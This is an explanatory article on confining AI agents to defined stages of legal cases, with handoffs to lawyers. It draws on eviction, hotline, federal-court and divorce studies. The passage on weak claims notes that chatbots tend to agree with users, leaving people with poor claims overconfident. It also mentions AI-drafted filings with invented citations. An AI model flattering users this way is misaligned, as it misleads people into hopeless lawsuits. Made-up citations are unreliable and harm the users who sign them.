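# Limiting AI agents to defined stages of a task, with handoffs to human experts

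## Splitting a person's case into stages

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal on someone's behalf, rather than only answering questions. Whoever deploys one can let it carry a task from start to finish, or let it handle some stages and require it to pass the rest to a human expert. A stage is a part of the task with its own input, output and end point. For example, a tenant in California whose landlord has sued to evict them must file a written reply, called an answer, within days. An agent can interview the tenant, read the landlord's papers and draft the answer. Whoever deploys the agent has to decide whether it should also negotiate with the landlord, and at what point a lawyer must take over.

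Anyone who builds such a service has to make three separate choices. The scope is the set of stages, kinds of case and actions that the agent may handle. For example, it might draft answers in cases about unpaid rent but never file them. An escalation trigger is a condition that requires the agent to stop and hand off, such as a tenant's remark that the court papers never reached her. The handoff is the transfer of the whole case, or of a single decision in it, from the agent to a human expert. Even with a sensible scope and a good trigger, the service still fails the tenant if the lawyer has no free appointment before the deadline.

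### Unbundling and the levels of legal help

Lawyers have divided cases in this way for decades. Forrest Mosten, an American family lawyer, introduced the term "unbundling" in a 1994 article, as Steinberg recounts in *In Pursuit of Justice?* (2011). Unbundled legal services, or limited-scope help, are a lawyer's help with one or a few stages of a case; full representation is a lawyer's help with the whole of it. Mosten broke the full bundle into seven tasks, which in an eviction might look like this:

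1. Gathering facts: the lease, the rent receipts, photographs of a leaking ceiling.
2. Advising the client on whether to fight, settle or move.
3. Discovering the opponent's facts, through formal demands to the landlord for documents and information.
4. Researching the law, for example the rules on what an eviction notice must contain.
5. Drafting letters and court documents, the answer among them.
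6. Negotiating with the landlord or the landlord's lawyer.
7. Appearing in court for the tenant.

Mosten used to explain the idea with popsicle sticks, according to IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. Each stick stood for one task, and once the string around the bundle came off, a client could take a single stick. Each task can also be divided further. In *Unbundling Legal Services in 2014*, Mosten (2014) listed several versions of drafting alone: the lawyer writes a letter or court paper for the client to send, comments on something the client has written, or sends a letter on the law firm's letterhead. Legal research could take 15 minutes or ten hours, with the client deciding who does it. "Drafting" is therefore too broad a definition of an agent's scope, because the versions differ in who sends the document and who the landlord thinks is on the other side.

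Middle-class clients choose which parts of a case to hire a lawyer for, but Steinberg points out that legal aid offices make that choice for poor clients. The offices are guided by their funders' priorities and, because they lack data, by their staff's intuition. An agent's user is closer to the poor client's position, because the developer fixes the agent's scope and the user can only accept it or not use the agent.

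In practice legal help comes at four levels, for which Stanford Law School's *New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help* gives these typical times:

| Level | Time per person | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline call | 5–10 minutes | Screening and referral, sometimes a brief answer or the name of the right form |
| Brief service | 45 minutes–2 hours | Advice, and often one standard document such as a letter or filing |
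| Limited scope | 3–10 hours | Help with one more complex motion, hearing or filing |
| Full representation | 40–200 hours | The whole case, including strategy, negotiation and court appearances |

The lightest full representation takes forty hours, enough time for twenty of the longest brief-service appointments, and legal aid offices have acted on that difference. Grantees of the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of civil legal aid in the United States, reported 535,783 cases completed with advice in 2008 and 74,672 by court action. This approach rests on the assumption, as a group of access-to-justice experts put it at a 1999 conference, that half a lawyer is better than none. Researchers can measure whether that is true, and for which parts of a lawyer's work.

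Time is only a rough guide to depth. Steinberg draws the line at the diagnostic interview, which hotline callers do not get and in which a lawyer learns the facts of the particular case and identifies the ones that matter legally. A chatbot that explains eviction in general belongs with the hotlines, while an agent that reads a tenant's papers and drafts from them is doing the lawyer's diagnostic work.

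### An eviction case from notice to trial

Most tenants facing eviction are self-represented litigants, people who go through a court case without a lawyer ("pro se" in the United States). In California in 2004, the share was 90%, according to figures Steinberg cites. The process is also fast, which leaves little time to fix a mistake.

A California landlord starts an eviction by giving the tenant a written notice to pay, fix a breach of the lease or leave within 3 to 90 days, according to Disability Rights California's self-help guide *Eviction*. If the notice lets the tenant pay or fix the breach, doing so in time ends the matter, as the flowchart in the City of San Francisco's *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction) Procedures* shows. Otherwise the landlord files a complaint with the court, and someone delivers it to the tenant with a summons. A tenant who is handed the papers has ten court days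 to respond, not counting weekends and court holidays. If the papers are left with another person at the address, or posted on the door and mailed, the ten court days start ten calendar days after the mailing date, under the counting rule in California Courts' *Ask for a default judgment*.

A tenant usually responds to an eviction case by filing an answer, a court form for denying false statements and setting out defences, such as the landlord's failure to make repairs. Orange County Superior Court warns in *I Have Been Sued (Tenant)* that a phone call to the landlord or a letter to the court does not count as a response. An agent that simply completes the answer form has chosen it over other possible responses on the tenant's behalf. A tenant who did not properly receive the papers can instead file a motion to quash service. If the landlord gave too little ground for eviction in the notice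 or complaint, the tenant can file a demurrer, which may delay the case by a few weeks or make the landlord start again. The court has no form for either and recommends getting legal advice on which response to file.

Missing the deadline is the first mistake that the tenant may be unable to undo. The tenant can still file a late answer until the landlord asks the court to enter a default, but can't know when that will happen. Once the court has entered the default, the tenant can no longer file an answer, according to California Courts. The sheriff can lock the tenant out roughly two weeks after the default judgment. Judges sometimes set a default aside, but Disability Rights California says this is rare. Stopping is therefore not automatically safe for an agent. If it stops because it is unsure and no lawyer picks up the case, the tenant loses without a hearing.

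Next comes discovery, the exchange of evidence, in which each side can demand documents, written answers and admissions from the other. A tenant who receives such a demand by hand has five calendar days to reply and must sign the reply under penalty of perjury. Requests for admission are especially dangerous because if the tenant does not reply in time, the landlord can ask the judge to treat every listed fact as admitted. A careless reply can do similar harm. In an example from Disability Rights California, a landlord asks a tenant to admit living at 123 Main Street, but the tenant lives in a small house behind it, at 123½, which is an illegal unit. A tenant who admits the address can no longer ask the judge to consider whether the unit is illegal, yet an agent could easily class the request as clerical.

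Either side can then ask for a trial date. According to the flowchart in Alameda County Superior Court's *Overview of an Unlawful Detainer* (2026), the court's notice covers both the trial and a mandatory settlement conference. The conference can be informal. In San Mateo County in 2009, Steinberg writes, the judge sent the parties into the courthouse hallway a week before trial to discuss a settlement, and landlord and tenant were often meeting face to face for the first time. Discussing a settlement is fairly safe at this stage because California law keeps settlement offers out of evidence, but a tenant who accepts a payment plan and misses one instalment may face eviction without further notice. An agent could therefore be allowed to discuss terms but not to commit to them. Even the tenant's own offers would need care, because the landlord may accept them.

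The trial takes place within 20 days after the landlord requests a date, according to Orange County Superior Court. In San Francisco, trials last one to four days. A tenant who wants a jury must request one before the trial. Missing evidence is not a reason to postpone the trial, and witnesses the tenant left off the witness list cannot testify. A tenant who loses can still ask the judge to delay the lockout by up to 40 days, according to Disability Rights California, though the landlord may insist on being paid for that time.

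### How far an agent resembles a lawyer with a limited job

There is little evidence on agents in such cases. In 2026, student teams at Stanford Law School worked with legal aid offices to build five AI prototypes, including one meant to spot defects in eviction notices and help produce the tenant's answer. None was ready for the public by the summer. The school's essay on new services describes systems that negotiate debts or manage custody cases, but these are fictional examples. Researchers have studied limited help from lawyers for longer, using the court files of people who got a drafted answer, or a lawyer for one negotiation, and handled the rest alone. Much of what they measured depends on the court, the opponent and the tenant, which stay the same when software writes the answer. If tenants with well-drafted answers still accept poor terms when negotiating in the courthouse hallway,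 better drafting will not help them much.

The comparison with lawyers is weaker on cost and availability. Lawyers ration their help because their hours are scarce, whereas an agent is cheap and available at any time. The San Mateo lawyers whom Steinberg studied interviewed each tenant for up to an hour or more, then drafted from the tenant's account and the face of the complaint, typically without further investigation. An agent could spend ten hours on photographs and court records and keep in touch with the tenant until trial. Even if brief help from a lawyer is found to achieve little, an agent that stays with the case may achieve more. Limits on agents also have to be based on what they do badly, what the law forbids them to do, or what the tenant cannot reverse, rather than on the shortage of hours that is the main reason for limiting lawyers' help.

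Other differences put the agent at a disadvantage. It may have no right to appear in court, and rules against the unauthorised practice of law may also keep it from giving legal advice. Sandefur and Burnett (2025) argue for relaxing those rules to let in new kinds of provider. A landlord's lawyer might concede less to software that cannot take the case to trial, in which case results from human negotiators would overstate what an agent could win. A lawyer who misreads a rule harms that lawyer's own clients, while an agent may repeat the mistake in every case within its scope.

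### Offers of help and use of help

Comparing people who had a lawyer with people who did not is an unreliable way to measure help, because the two groups may differ from the start. Steinberg, whose own study had no random assignment, suggests that tenants who could see no obvious defence may have been the most likely to seek limited help, which would make the help look worse than it was. Random assignment deals with this problem. A legal aid office with more eligible applicants than it can serve draws lots to decide who receives an offer of help. Apart from chance variation, the two groups then differ only in the offer, and match even in traits that nobody recorded. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of earlier studies of whether lawyers change the outcome of civil cases and found only two, both randomised, really worthy of belief.

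Choosing who gets help by lottery is fair when there isn't enough help for everyone. The San Mateo clinics could see every tenant who came, so turning some away at random would have been hard to defend. Agents will seldom run short of capacity, so trials of them may more often have to compare two scopes for the agent, or two kinds of handoff, than compare help with no help.

A lottery can decide who is offered a lawyer, but nobody can ethically force people to use one or stop them from finding one elsewhere. In a 2001 experiment in New York City's housing court, 56.0% of the tenants in the offered group had a lawyer, compared with 3.7% of the others, by Greiner and Pattanayak's figures. The difference was 52.3 percentage points. Suppose that having a lawyer raises a tenant's chance of keeping the home by 20 points. If the offer works only by getting some tenants a lawyer, results in the two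 groups will differ by 0.523 × 20, or about 10.5 points. This is the effect of the offer. Dividing it by 0.523 gives the effect of having a lawyer, for tenants who would have one with the offer but not without it. Dropping the people who never took up the offer could bias the comparison, because they are likely to differ from those who did.

Greiner and Pattanayak defend measuring the effect of an offer of representation with the extreme case of an office where only 3% of the people who receive an offer end up with representation, but those few do very well. Hardly anyone would call that office a success. An agent's handoff to a lawyer is the same kind of offer. The tenant may not call the lawyer, and the lawyer may not take the case, so the handoff's value depends on how many tenants end up with a lawyer as well as on what the lawyer does for them.

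## Help with preparing documents

The simplest limit on an agent is to have it prepare the court documents and leave everything else to the person. The agent drafts from the person's facts and stops when the document is ready to sign. It needs no right to appear in court, and the person can read the document before filing it. Many legal aid offices limited their lawyers to the same work, and supporters of unbundling were confident that it helped. Steinberg notes that in 2003 a task force of the American Bar Association wrote that a partly represented person is more effective in court than one with no lawyer.

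A good argument for that confidence is that many tenants have a defence without knowing it, and an hour with a lawyer is enough to get it onto paper. For example, a tenant who is behind on the rent may not realise that the landlord's failure to make repairs can defeat the eviction.

But hardly anyone had checked whether tenants helped this way did better. Steinberg found only two published studies of unbundled help. In one, from 1997, researchers in Maryland surveyed 275 people whom law students had advised on family cases. Those whose cases had ended rated the help 8.8 out of 10, but the researchers did not check whether it had changed the outcome. In the other, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles compared 50 tenants advised at a courthouse self-help centre with 50 who were not. Among the 39 who settled, the advised tenants got no better terms.

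### Ghostwriting

American lawyers call it ghostwriting when a lawyer writes a court paper that the client signs and files as a self-represented litigant. In the 1990s three federal trial judges condemned the practice. Courts are supposed to read papers from people without lawyers generously, so a client with a hidden lawyer could get leniency that the opponent did not. The judges also worried about whom to punish if the paper was frivolous. One of them objected to lawyers who shape a case "while standing in the shadow of the Courthouse door". Defenders replied that a judge can usually tell when a lawyer has drafted a paper.

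Steinberg writes that by 2011, states differed on whether lawyers who helped prepare a document had to disclose their involvement. California, Arizona and Missouri let the lawyer stay anonymous. Florida and New Hampshire required a note on the document saying that a lawyer had helped, and New York and Colorado required the lawyer's name. Critics of requiring names feared that judges would press an identified lawyer into taking the whole case.

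An agent that drafts a document is also a ghostwriter, because the user signs the paper. The user has to answer for any invented citation in it, but is probably the person least able to spot one. Since 2002, the American Bar Association's rules have allowed a lawyer to limit the job if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. At some of the San Mateo clinics that Steinberg studied, tenants signed an agreement that the lawyers would help with the answer but could not promise anything more. A drafting agent could at least get similar consent before it starts, and list the steps that the user will have to handle alone.

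### What drafted answers achieved in San Mateo

Steinberg reviewed all 474 evictions filed in San Mateo County, California, between 19 May and 7 August 2009. She removed commercial cases and those in which the tenant had hired another lawyer, and added 20 cases from a Stanford Law School clinic that represented tenants fully. Her final sample had 421 tenants. The Legal Aid Society of San Mateo County had drafted answers for 96 of them, and its lawyers also negotiated for about half of those 96 on the day of the settlement conference. Another 305 had no legal help that Steinberg could find.

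| Result | No help (305) | Drafted answer, half with negotiation (96) | Full representation (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost by default | 51% | 3% | 0% |
| Raised a defence that the law recognises | 59% | 97% | not given |
| Kept the home | 14% | 18% | 55% |
| Average days to move out, for those who lost the home | 47 | 54 | 97 |
| Paid the landlord | 61% | 71% | 0% |
| Received money from the landlord | 2% | 0% | 55% |
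| Paid more than they could have owed in rent and damages | 55% | 51% | 0% |

*All rows after the first leave out tenants who defaulted.*

Help with drafting worked as intended at the start of the case. Half of the unassisted tenants lost without a hearing, while almost no tenants with a drafted answer did. The drafted answers were also better than those tenants wrote alone. Of the unassisted tenants who filed an answer, 41% raised no legally recognised defence.

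The later results were much less encouraging. Tenants with drafted answers kept their homes slightly more often than unassisted tenants and had a week longer to move, but they also paid the landlord more often. None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, both groups paid more than the most they could have owed, which Steinberg calculated by adding the unpaid rent to a daily charge for staying on. A tenant who owed $900 for May and stayed until 15 June at $30 a day would owe at most $1,350. Tenants with drafted answers paid an average of 1.27 times their maximum, and unassisted tenants paid 1.37 times theirs. Most of those who overpaid had agreed to the amount in a settlement.

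The quality of the answer made no measurable difference either. Among tenants without full representation, 16% of those who raised a recognised defence kept their homes, compared with 14% of those who did not, and both groups had about 51 days to move. Steinberg suggests that few cases reached a trial, where a defence would matter most, and that judges may give even valid defences too little weight. More than 125 tenants in the sample asked for a jury, but no jury trial took place. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes better drafting software will fix the problem, because the lawyers' answers were already close to perfect by this measure.

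Tenants who had help with negotiation as well as drafting did no better overall than those who had help with drafting only. They kept their homes in 14% of cases, compared with 20% for those with drafting only, and had 45 days to move instead of 57. They paid the landlord more often (75% against 68%), though fewer paid above the maximum (46% against 55%). These differences could also be due to chance. Steinberg offers two explanations but tested neither. One is that landlords had little reason to concede anything because they knew the lawyer would be gone by the trial. The other is that the lawyers expected the worst at trial and advised tenants to accept poor offers, though most landlords who won at trial did not pursue their costs or lawyers' fees.

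### How far to trust the San Mateo figures

The sample was small, with only about 50 unassisted tenants and 70 with drafted answers who had a known result other than default. A rough calculation from Steinberg's percentages suggests that the four-point difference in keeping the home could reflect anything from a nine-point loss to a 17-point gain. The study therefore cannot rule out a benefit large enough to matter to tenants.

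Drafting could help mainly by getting tenants to file an answer at all, and a comparison that leaves out defaults misses this effect. Every tenant who defaulted lost the home. If they are counted, about 3% of unassisted tenants with a known result kept their homes, against about 17% of those with drafted answers. This comparison is the most favorable to drafting because it attributes every answer the assisted tenants filed to the lawyers' help. Steinberg cautions that tenants who found their way to a clinic were probably the most motivated and might have answered anyway. The other comparison, among tenants who answered, probably understates the effect because it compares nearly everyone the clinics helped with only the half of unassisted tenants who managed to respond alone. The real effect of drafting probably lies between the two.

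Among tenants without full representation, those who answered had 51 days to move on average, compared with 21 for those who defaulted. But 67% of those who answered ended up paying the landlord, and the average payment was $4,197. Only 9% of defaulting tenants paid, because landlords who got the home back quickly rarely pursued the money. An agent that drafts an answer should therefore warn the tenant that fighting the case may cost money as well as give them more time to move.

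The results for full representation are striking, but they need the most caution. Stanford's clinic chose cases that suited its students. It was less likely to take tenants whose answer was due in under five days, and for the first six months it took no cases about unpaid rent, which made up 65% of the whole sample. Tenants who owe no rent are less likely to end up paying any. The clinic sometimes took whoever came to fill its docket at the start of term, but nobody assigned tenants to it at random. Steinberg had also supervised students there. And since the clinic was the only office in the county that regularly gave tenants full representation, landlords may have found it cheaper to give way in those few cases than they would if every tenant had a lawyer.

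The foreclosure crisis distorted the comparison further. Banks evicting people after a foreclosure nearly always wanted the home and seldom asked for money. Such cases made up 30% of the unassisted group, 20% of the drafting group and 10% of the fully represented group. This difference alone would make unassisted tenants look worse at keeping their homes and better at avoiding payments, which is the pattern in the table. Later researchers ran randomised trials of help for tenants facing eviction to avoid such problems.

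### AI drafting in the federal courts

Since late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, drafted for almost nothing. Most people who do this use general chatbots, which no legal service has limited to particular stages or kinds of case. Even so, like San Mateo's tenants, they get the document written for them and handle the court themselves.

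*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Their share had reached 22.30% by the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. The number of cases filed by lawyers hardly changed, so there is no clear sign that people were dropping their lawyers.

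To see how AI-drafted cases fared, Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two broad categories, civil rights and a group of other claims under federal statutes. Nobody had recorded who used AI, so he scored the text on three traits that earlier research had linked to AI writing:

- sentences of unusually even length
- frequent use of words that chatbots favour
- a more varied vocabulary.

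He flagged complaints with a high combined score. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so he subtracted the share flagged in that period. Among complaints that people wrote without a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 in other free-form complaints from the same period. But they did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the others. Nearly 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. Plaintiffs won about three of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 28 of the other 333. These numbers are too small to show a difference.

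Timing may explain part of the gap in dismissals. Cohen-Sasson could only count cases that had ended. The share of flagged complaints rose steadily through 2025, so flagged cases are newer on average, and a new case that is already over must have ended quickly, often because a judge dismissed it. He acknowledges the general problem and says the gap needs measuring again once more cases have finished.

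Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, handled the timing better. They used records of more than 4.5 million federal cases and, for results, compared only what had happened within 180 days of filing, for cases old enough to have had the full 180 days. They found a similar rise, from about 11% of cases with a self-represented party to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. But the results of those cases barely moved:

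| Result within 180 days, self-represented cases | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shah and Levy measured all self-represented cases, whether or not AI had drafted the papers. If one complaint in seven is AI-drafted and those are dismissed 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. The totals could easily stay nearly unchanged even if AI-drafted complaints had a real disadvantage or a modest advantage.

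Courts got busier. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry is a line in the court's record of a case, such as a motion or an order. Part of the increase came from more cases, but entries per case also rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. They rose 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, so lawyers may also be writing more with AI. People without lawyers now seem able to keep producing papers after the complaint, which San Mateo's tenants mostly could not do. So far the extra papers have not made cases end sooner or brought more than a handful of wins.

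Most of these self-represented litigants chose to sue. The number of federal cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, to 39,167 in 2025, while the number in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Tenants facing eviction are defendants, and their cases go to state courts, so the federal figures are little evidence of whether AI helps tenants answer an eviction suit in time.

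### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy also used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, to check 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, some by lawyers and some by people without lawyers. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026.

In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported that one AI-writing detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers then built a test set from filings in which judges had found made-up citations, where they could be sure that someone had used AI. After calibrating the detector against this set, they estimated that more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 showed signs of AI drafting. The share was similar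 in San Francisco, and both figures exclude debt-collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. The exact percentages are uncertain, but AI drafting is clearly common and growing.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's data cannot show that AI brought these people to court. Self-represented filings were already growing from 2021. Household debt was growing too, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. The reply adds that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before AI chatbots were widely used.

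Shah and Levy had said that they could not identify a causal effect, though they think the pattern is hard to explain without AI. Some rival explanations fit poorly. Rising debt should have increased the number of defendants without lawyers, but that number fell. Federal enforcement retreated too late to explain the rise in the self-represented share, which had already reached 14.5% in 2024. The increase was also concentrated in types of case where standard documents help a lot, and it was barely visible in fields such as patents. AI probably explains a good part of the rise, but nobody can say how much.

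### Weak claims and weak help

If AI-drafted complaints do fail more often, the reason may be weak claims rather than poor drafting. Writing a complaint used to take so much effort that many people gave up, and those who asked a lawyer might be told that they had no case. Cohen-Sasson calls that effort a "friction filter" in an interview for Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. AI removes it, and chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a person with a poor claim may come away more confident than before. The dismissal rate could then be high even if the drafting was excellent, because more hopeless cases would be reaching the courts.

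The help may also have been weak. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can add citations far more easily than it can find out what happened to the plaintiff. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers describe their problems in ways that language models handle badly, so a model that does well on legal tests may do worse with a real user. James Tyminski, a lawyer for defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes AI helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski, the other side's lawyer, thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer of her own.

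Other users do better. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager whose son was rejected by several universities, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and found none that would take his discrimination cases. With AI, he has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the cases. He uses it to analyse and respond to his opponents' filings as well as to draft the complaint, so he relies on it for more than drafting.

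The court data cannot show whether the claims are weak or the help with preparing them is. To find out, researchers could ask lawyers to grade the claims in a sample of complaints without knowing how the cases ended, or read the dismissal orders to see whether judges objected to the claim itself or to how the plaintiff presented it. The answer affects where to limit an agent. If the claims are weak, the agent needs to assess the claim before drafting anything and tell the user when not to sue, whereas if the help is weak, it needs a longer interview and access to the user's documents.

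San Mateo's tenants give some evidence on this because they did not choose to go to court, so cheap drafting could not have led them to bring a bad lawsuit. Some may have had no good defence, and Steinberg checked only whether the law recognised their defences, not whether the facts supported them. But nearly all of them had a proper answer on file, and most still lost their homes. After filing, they lacked evidence, someone to argue for them and a landlord who feared a trial, and a better answer would not have given them any of these.

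Help with drafting alone looks more promising where the document decides the matter. Steinberg suggests uncontested guardianships, visa applications and requests to clear a criminal record, though she had no data on them. The Maryland clients were also happiest with the help when nobody disputed what they were entitled to. In contested cases, drafting can get people a hearing they would otherwise have missed, which is sometimes valuable. Settlements reached within 180 days in self-represented federal cases rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter. If AI brought some of those plaintiffs to court, they got settlements they would not otherwise have had, although the records do not show how good the terms were.

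An agent limited to drafting should treat the two sides of a lawsuit differently. Someone who wants to sue can often wait a week for a lawyer's opinion on whether the claim is any good, provided no filing deadline is close. A tenant with days left to answer a suit usually can't wait, so the agent should finish the answer first, and the tenant can then look for a lawyer to handle the rest of the case.

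## Steps left for the person to carry out

Any agent that only drafts or advises leaves some steps to the person. A tenant with a finished answer to a lawsuit, for example, still has to sign it and file it before the deadline. Legal hotlines have worked this way for decades. A lawyer or paralegal explains what to do about the problem, but the caller has to do it, and the hotline rarely learns whether that happened.

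*The Hotline Outcomes Assessment Study* (Pearson and Davis, 2002) examined what people did after calling legal hotlines. Interviewers tried to reach 5,087 people who had called five hotlines in Arkansas, California, Illinois, Michigan and Washington state, and spoke to 2,034 of them three to six months after the call. The study left out callers for whom the hotline had found a lawyer to take the whole case. Two experienced legal aid lawyers then read each caller's file and account of events, and judged how the case had gone.

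### What callers did with the advice

| Three to six months after the call | Share of 2,018 callers |
|---|---|
| Acted and succeeded | 25% |
| Had not acted | 21% |
| Case still pending | 19% |
| Acted without success | 17% |
| Had only needed information | 9% |
| Result unclear | 9% |

Excluding pending and unclear cases, 48% were successful. But the successes include callers who only wanted information and so had nothing to do afterwards. Among the 1,258 callers who had a task and a known result, 40% did the task and succeeded, 27% did it and failed, and 33% had not done it.

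About a quarter of those who had not acted did not understand what they were supposed to do. Another quarter were too afraid to try, or lacked the time or initiative. Another 10% could not find or afford the private lawyer the hotline told them to hire. Some of the rest had sensible reasons for doing nothing, and the lawyers counted those cases as good results.

The lawyers also judged why cases had turned out badly. In 13% of the cases with a known result, the caller had not understood the advice, had found it too complicated to follow, or was waiting for a call back that the hotline did not plan to make. Fear, discouragement or lack of time accounted for another 9%. Only 6% of callers had followed the advice and lost.

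Pearson and Davis conclude that callers who understand and follow the advice tend to win, which is probably too generous. In the lawyers' first count, 340 callers had acted without success, but in the second only 90 had followed the advice and lost. The second count leaves out hopeless cases and includes partial successes among the good results. Callers who followed through may also have had easier tasks than those who gave up, so those who gave up might not have done as well if they had acted. Even in the first count, though, more callers did nothing than tried and failed.

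Results varied a great deal with what the hotline had done:

| What the hotline did | Cases | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a letter, filled in a form or made calls for the caller | 49 | 69% |
| Advised on dealing with a landlord, creditor, ex-partner or other private party | 263 | 59% |
| Advised on going to court without a lawyer | 303 | 46% |
| Referred the caller to another legal service | 48 | 42% |
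| Advised on dealing with a government agency | 83 | 33% |
| Told the caller to hire a private lawyer | 128 | 11% |

Callers did best when hotline staff did the task for them. There were only 49 such cases, and the staff probably chose problems that a letter or phone call could solve. Still, Pearson and Davis recommend that staff write the letter when they can, rather than explain to the caller how to write one.

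Telling callers to hire a lawyer worked worst of all the advice in the study. The 11% understates how well it worked, because the lawyers put callers who had solved their problem with a private lawyer in a separate category and left them out of the calculation. But only 18% of the callers who got this advice hired a lawyer. Never reaching or receiving the recommended service is one form of referral failure. An agent gives the same advice when it ends a conversation by suggesting that the user consult a lawyer.

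People are much more likely to act when the task is small. *Legal Hotlines Client Outcome Study 2006* (Ehrlich and Lanier, 2006) followed callers whom staff at seven hotlines had advised to do one manageable thing, such as writing to a debt collector or applying for a benefit. Among those who responded, 72% of callers with consumer problems and 78% of those with benefits problems had done it. More than half of those who acted said their situation had improved, and many of the others were still waiting for a reply. The cases were deliberately simple, so the figures don't show what happens when someone has to see a lawsuit through.

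### Callers who fared worst

Among callers with a clearly good or bad result, 26% of those who had left school by eighth grade had a good one, compared with 53% of college graduates. The share was 28% among people with no income. It was 31% among Spanish speakers, compared with 47% among English speakers. Although the hotlines had served the Spanish speakers in Spanish, 47% of them failed because they did not understand the advice, could not manage it or were waiting for a call, more than twice the share among English speakers.

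Practical problems mattered too. Callers with inflexible work, school or childcare schedules had a good result in 34% of cases, compared with 49% for other callers. Trouble with transport made a difference of 11 percentage points. A disability or serious illness in the household made almost no difference.

The hotlines would have had trouble spotting these callers by asking whether they had understood. When interviewers asked why the hotline had not been more helpful, only 14 people said they could not understand what it told them. Of the 724 callers whose files recorded advice on representing themselves in court, 258 recalled getting any, although the layout of the questionnaire may explain part of that gap. A quarter of the callers who did not follow the advice, or followed it and lost, rated the hotline "very helpful". A developer who judges an agent by its users' ratings could easily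 miss that many of them did nothing afterwards.

Direct questions can reveal obstacles that case files miss. When interviewers asked, 12% of callers said they had trouble reading or speaking English, but the hotlines had noted limited English in only 4% of the files. An agent could ask at the start whether the user can get to the courthouse on a weekday, has a printer, and can read the forms.

Housing cases had the best results in the survey, with 63% rated good, but that figure probably overstates tenants' success because interviewers could not reach many of the people who had lost their homes and moved. The survey also can't show what the same callers would have achieved with more help, so researchers needed to assign help by lottery to find out.

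### The Philadelphia divorce trial

Philadelphia VIP, a charity that matches poor residents with volunteer lawyers, had far more requests for help with divorces than it could meet. Between January 2011 and July 2013, Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues randomly assigned 311 people who wanted a divorce to one of two kinds of help (*Trapped in Marriage*, 2018). For 74 people, the charity searched for a volunteer lawyer. It gave the other 237 self-help materials, offered to answer their questions by phone, and referred a few of them to a reduced-fee lawyer scheme. The team published the main results in a journal as *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021).

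| Result | Search for a lawyer (74) | Self-help (237) |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce case on file in Philadelphia within 18 months | 54% | 14% |
| Divorced in Philadelphia within three years | 46% | 9% |
| Case on file in any of seven counties within 18 months | 61% | 36% |
| Divorced in any of seven counties within three years | 50% | 25% |

These are the effects of being offered a lawyer. In the first group, 65 of the 74 people ended up with a lawyer, and some people in the self-help group found one elsewhere. The researchers estimate that actually having a lawyer raised the chance of a divorce across the seven counties by about 64 percentage points, though the data are consistent with anything from 27 to 90 points.

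Only 12 people in the self-help group got divorced without hiring a lawyer or being sued by their spouse, and 11 of them did so outside Philadelphia. Most of the group's cases outside the city were in Cameron and Potter, two rural counties that charged about $85 and handled divorces by post if both spouses agreed. Philadelphians were not supposed to file there, and a spouse who objected could have the case thrown out. The number of people who took this risk suggests that they wanted a divorce and that Philadelphia's procedure had stopped them from getting one there.

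The law was simple. Everyone in the study who got divorced did so because both spouses agreed or because they had lived apart for two years. Of the 37 people in the lawyer group who got divorced, 30 received an order that only ended the marriage. The lawyers had little to argue. The 45 cases filed in that group led to one court hearing and three contested motions, and no judge ruled on the motions. The lawyers mostly filled in forms, made sure that the spouse received them, and kept the case moving.

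Without a lawyer, a person seeking a divorce by consent faced roughly these steps:

1. Find the instructions. The court's self-help centre did not help with simple divorces and sent people to a law library several blocks away. The library sold a 166-page manual for $16.20, or people could print it themselves. Neither clerks nor librarians would say which forms to use.
2. Pay about $329 by card or money order, or ask for a waiver with photo ID and proof of a low income. If the person had a lawyer, the lawyer's word was enough.
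3. File the papers at an office that closed at 4 p.m. and did not open at weekends. The court accepted filings by post, but the manual said that it did not.
4. Get the papers to the spouse within 30 days. If the spouse would not sign for them, this meant certified mail or finding someone other than a relative to hand them over.
5. Wait 90 days, after which both spouses had to sign statements of consent and get them to the court within another 30 days.
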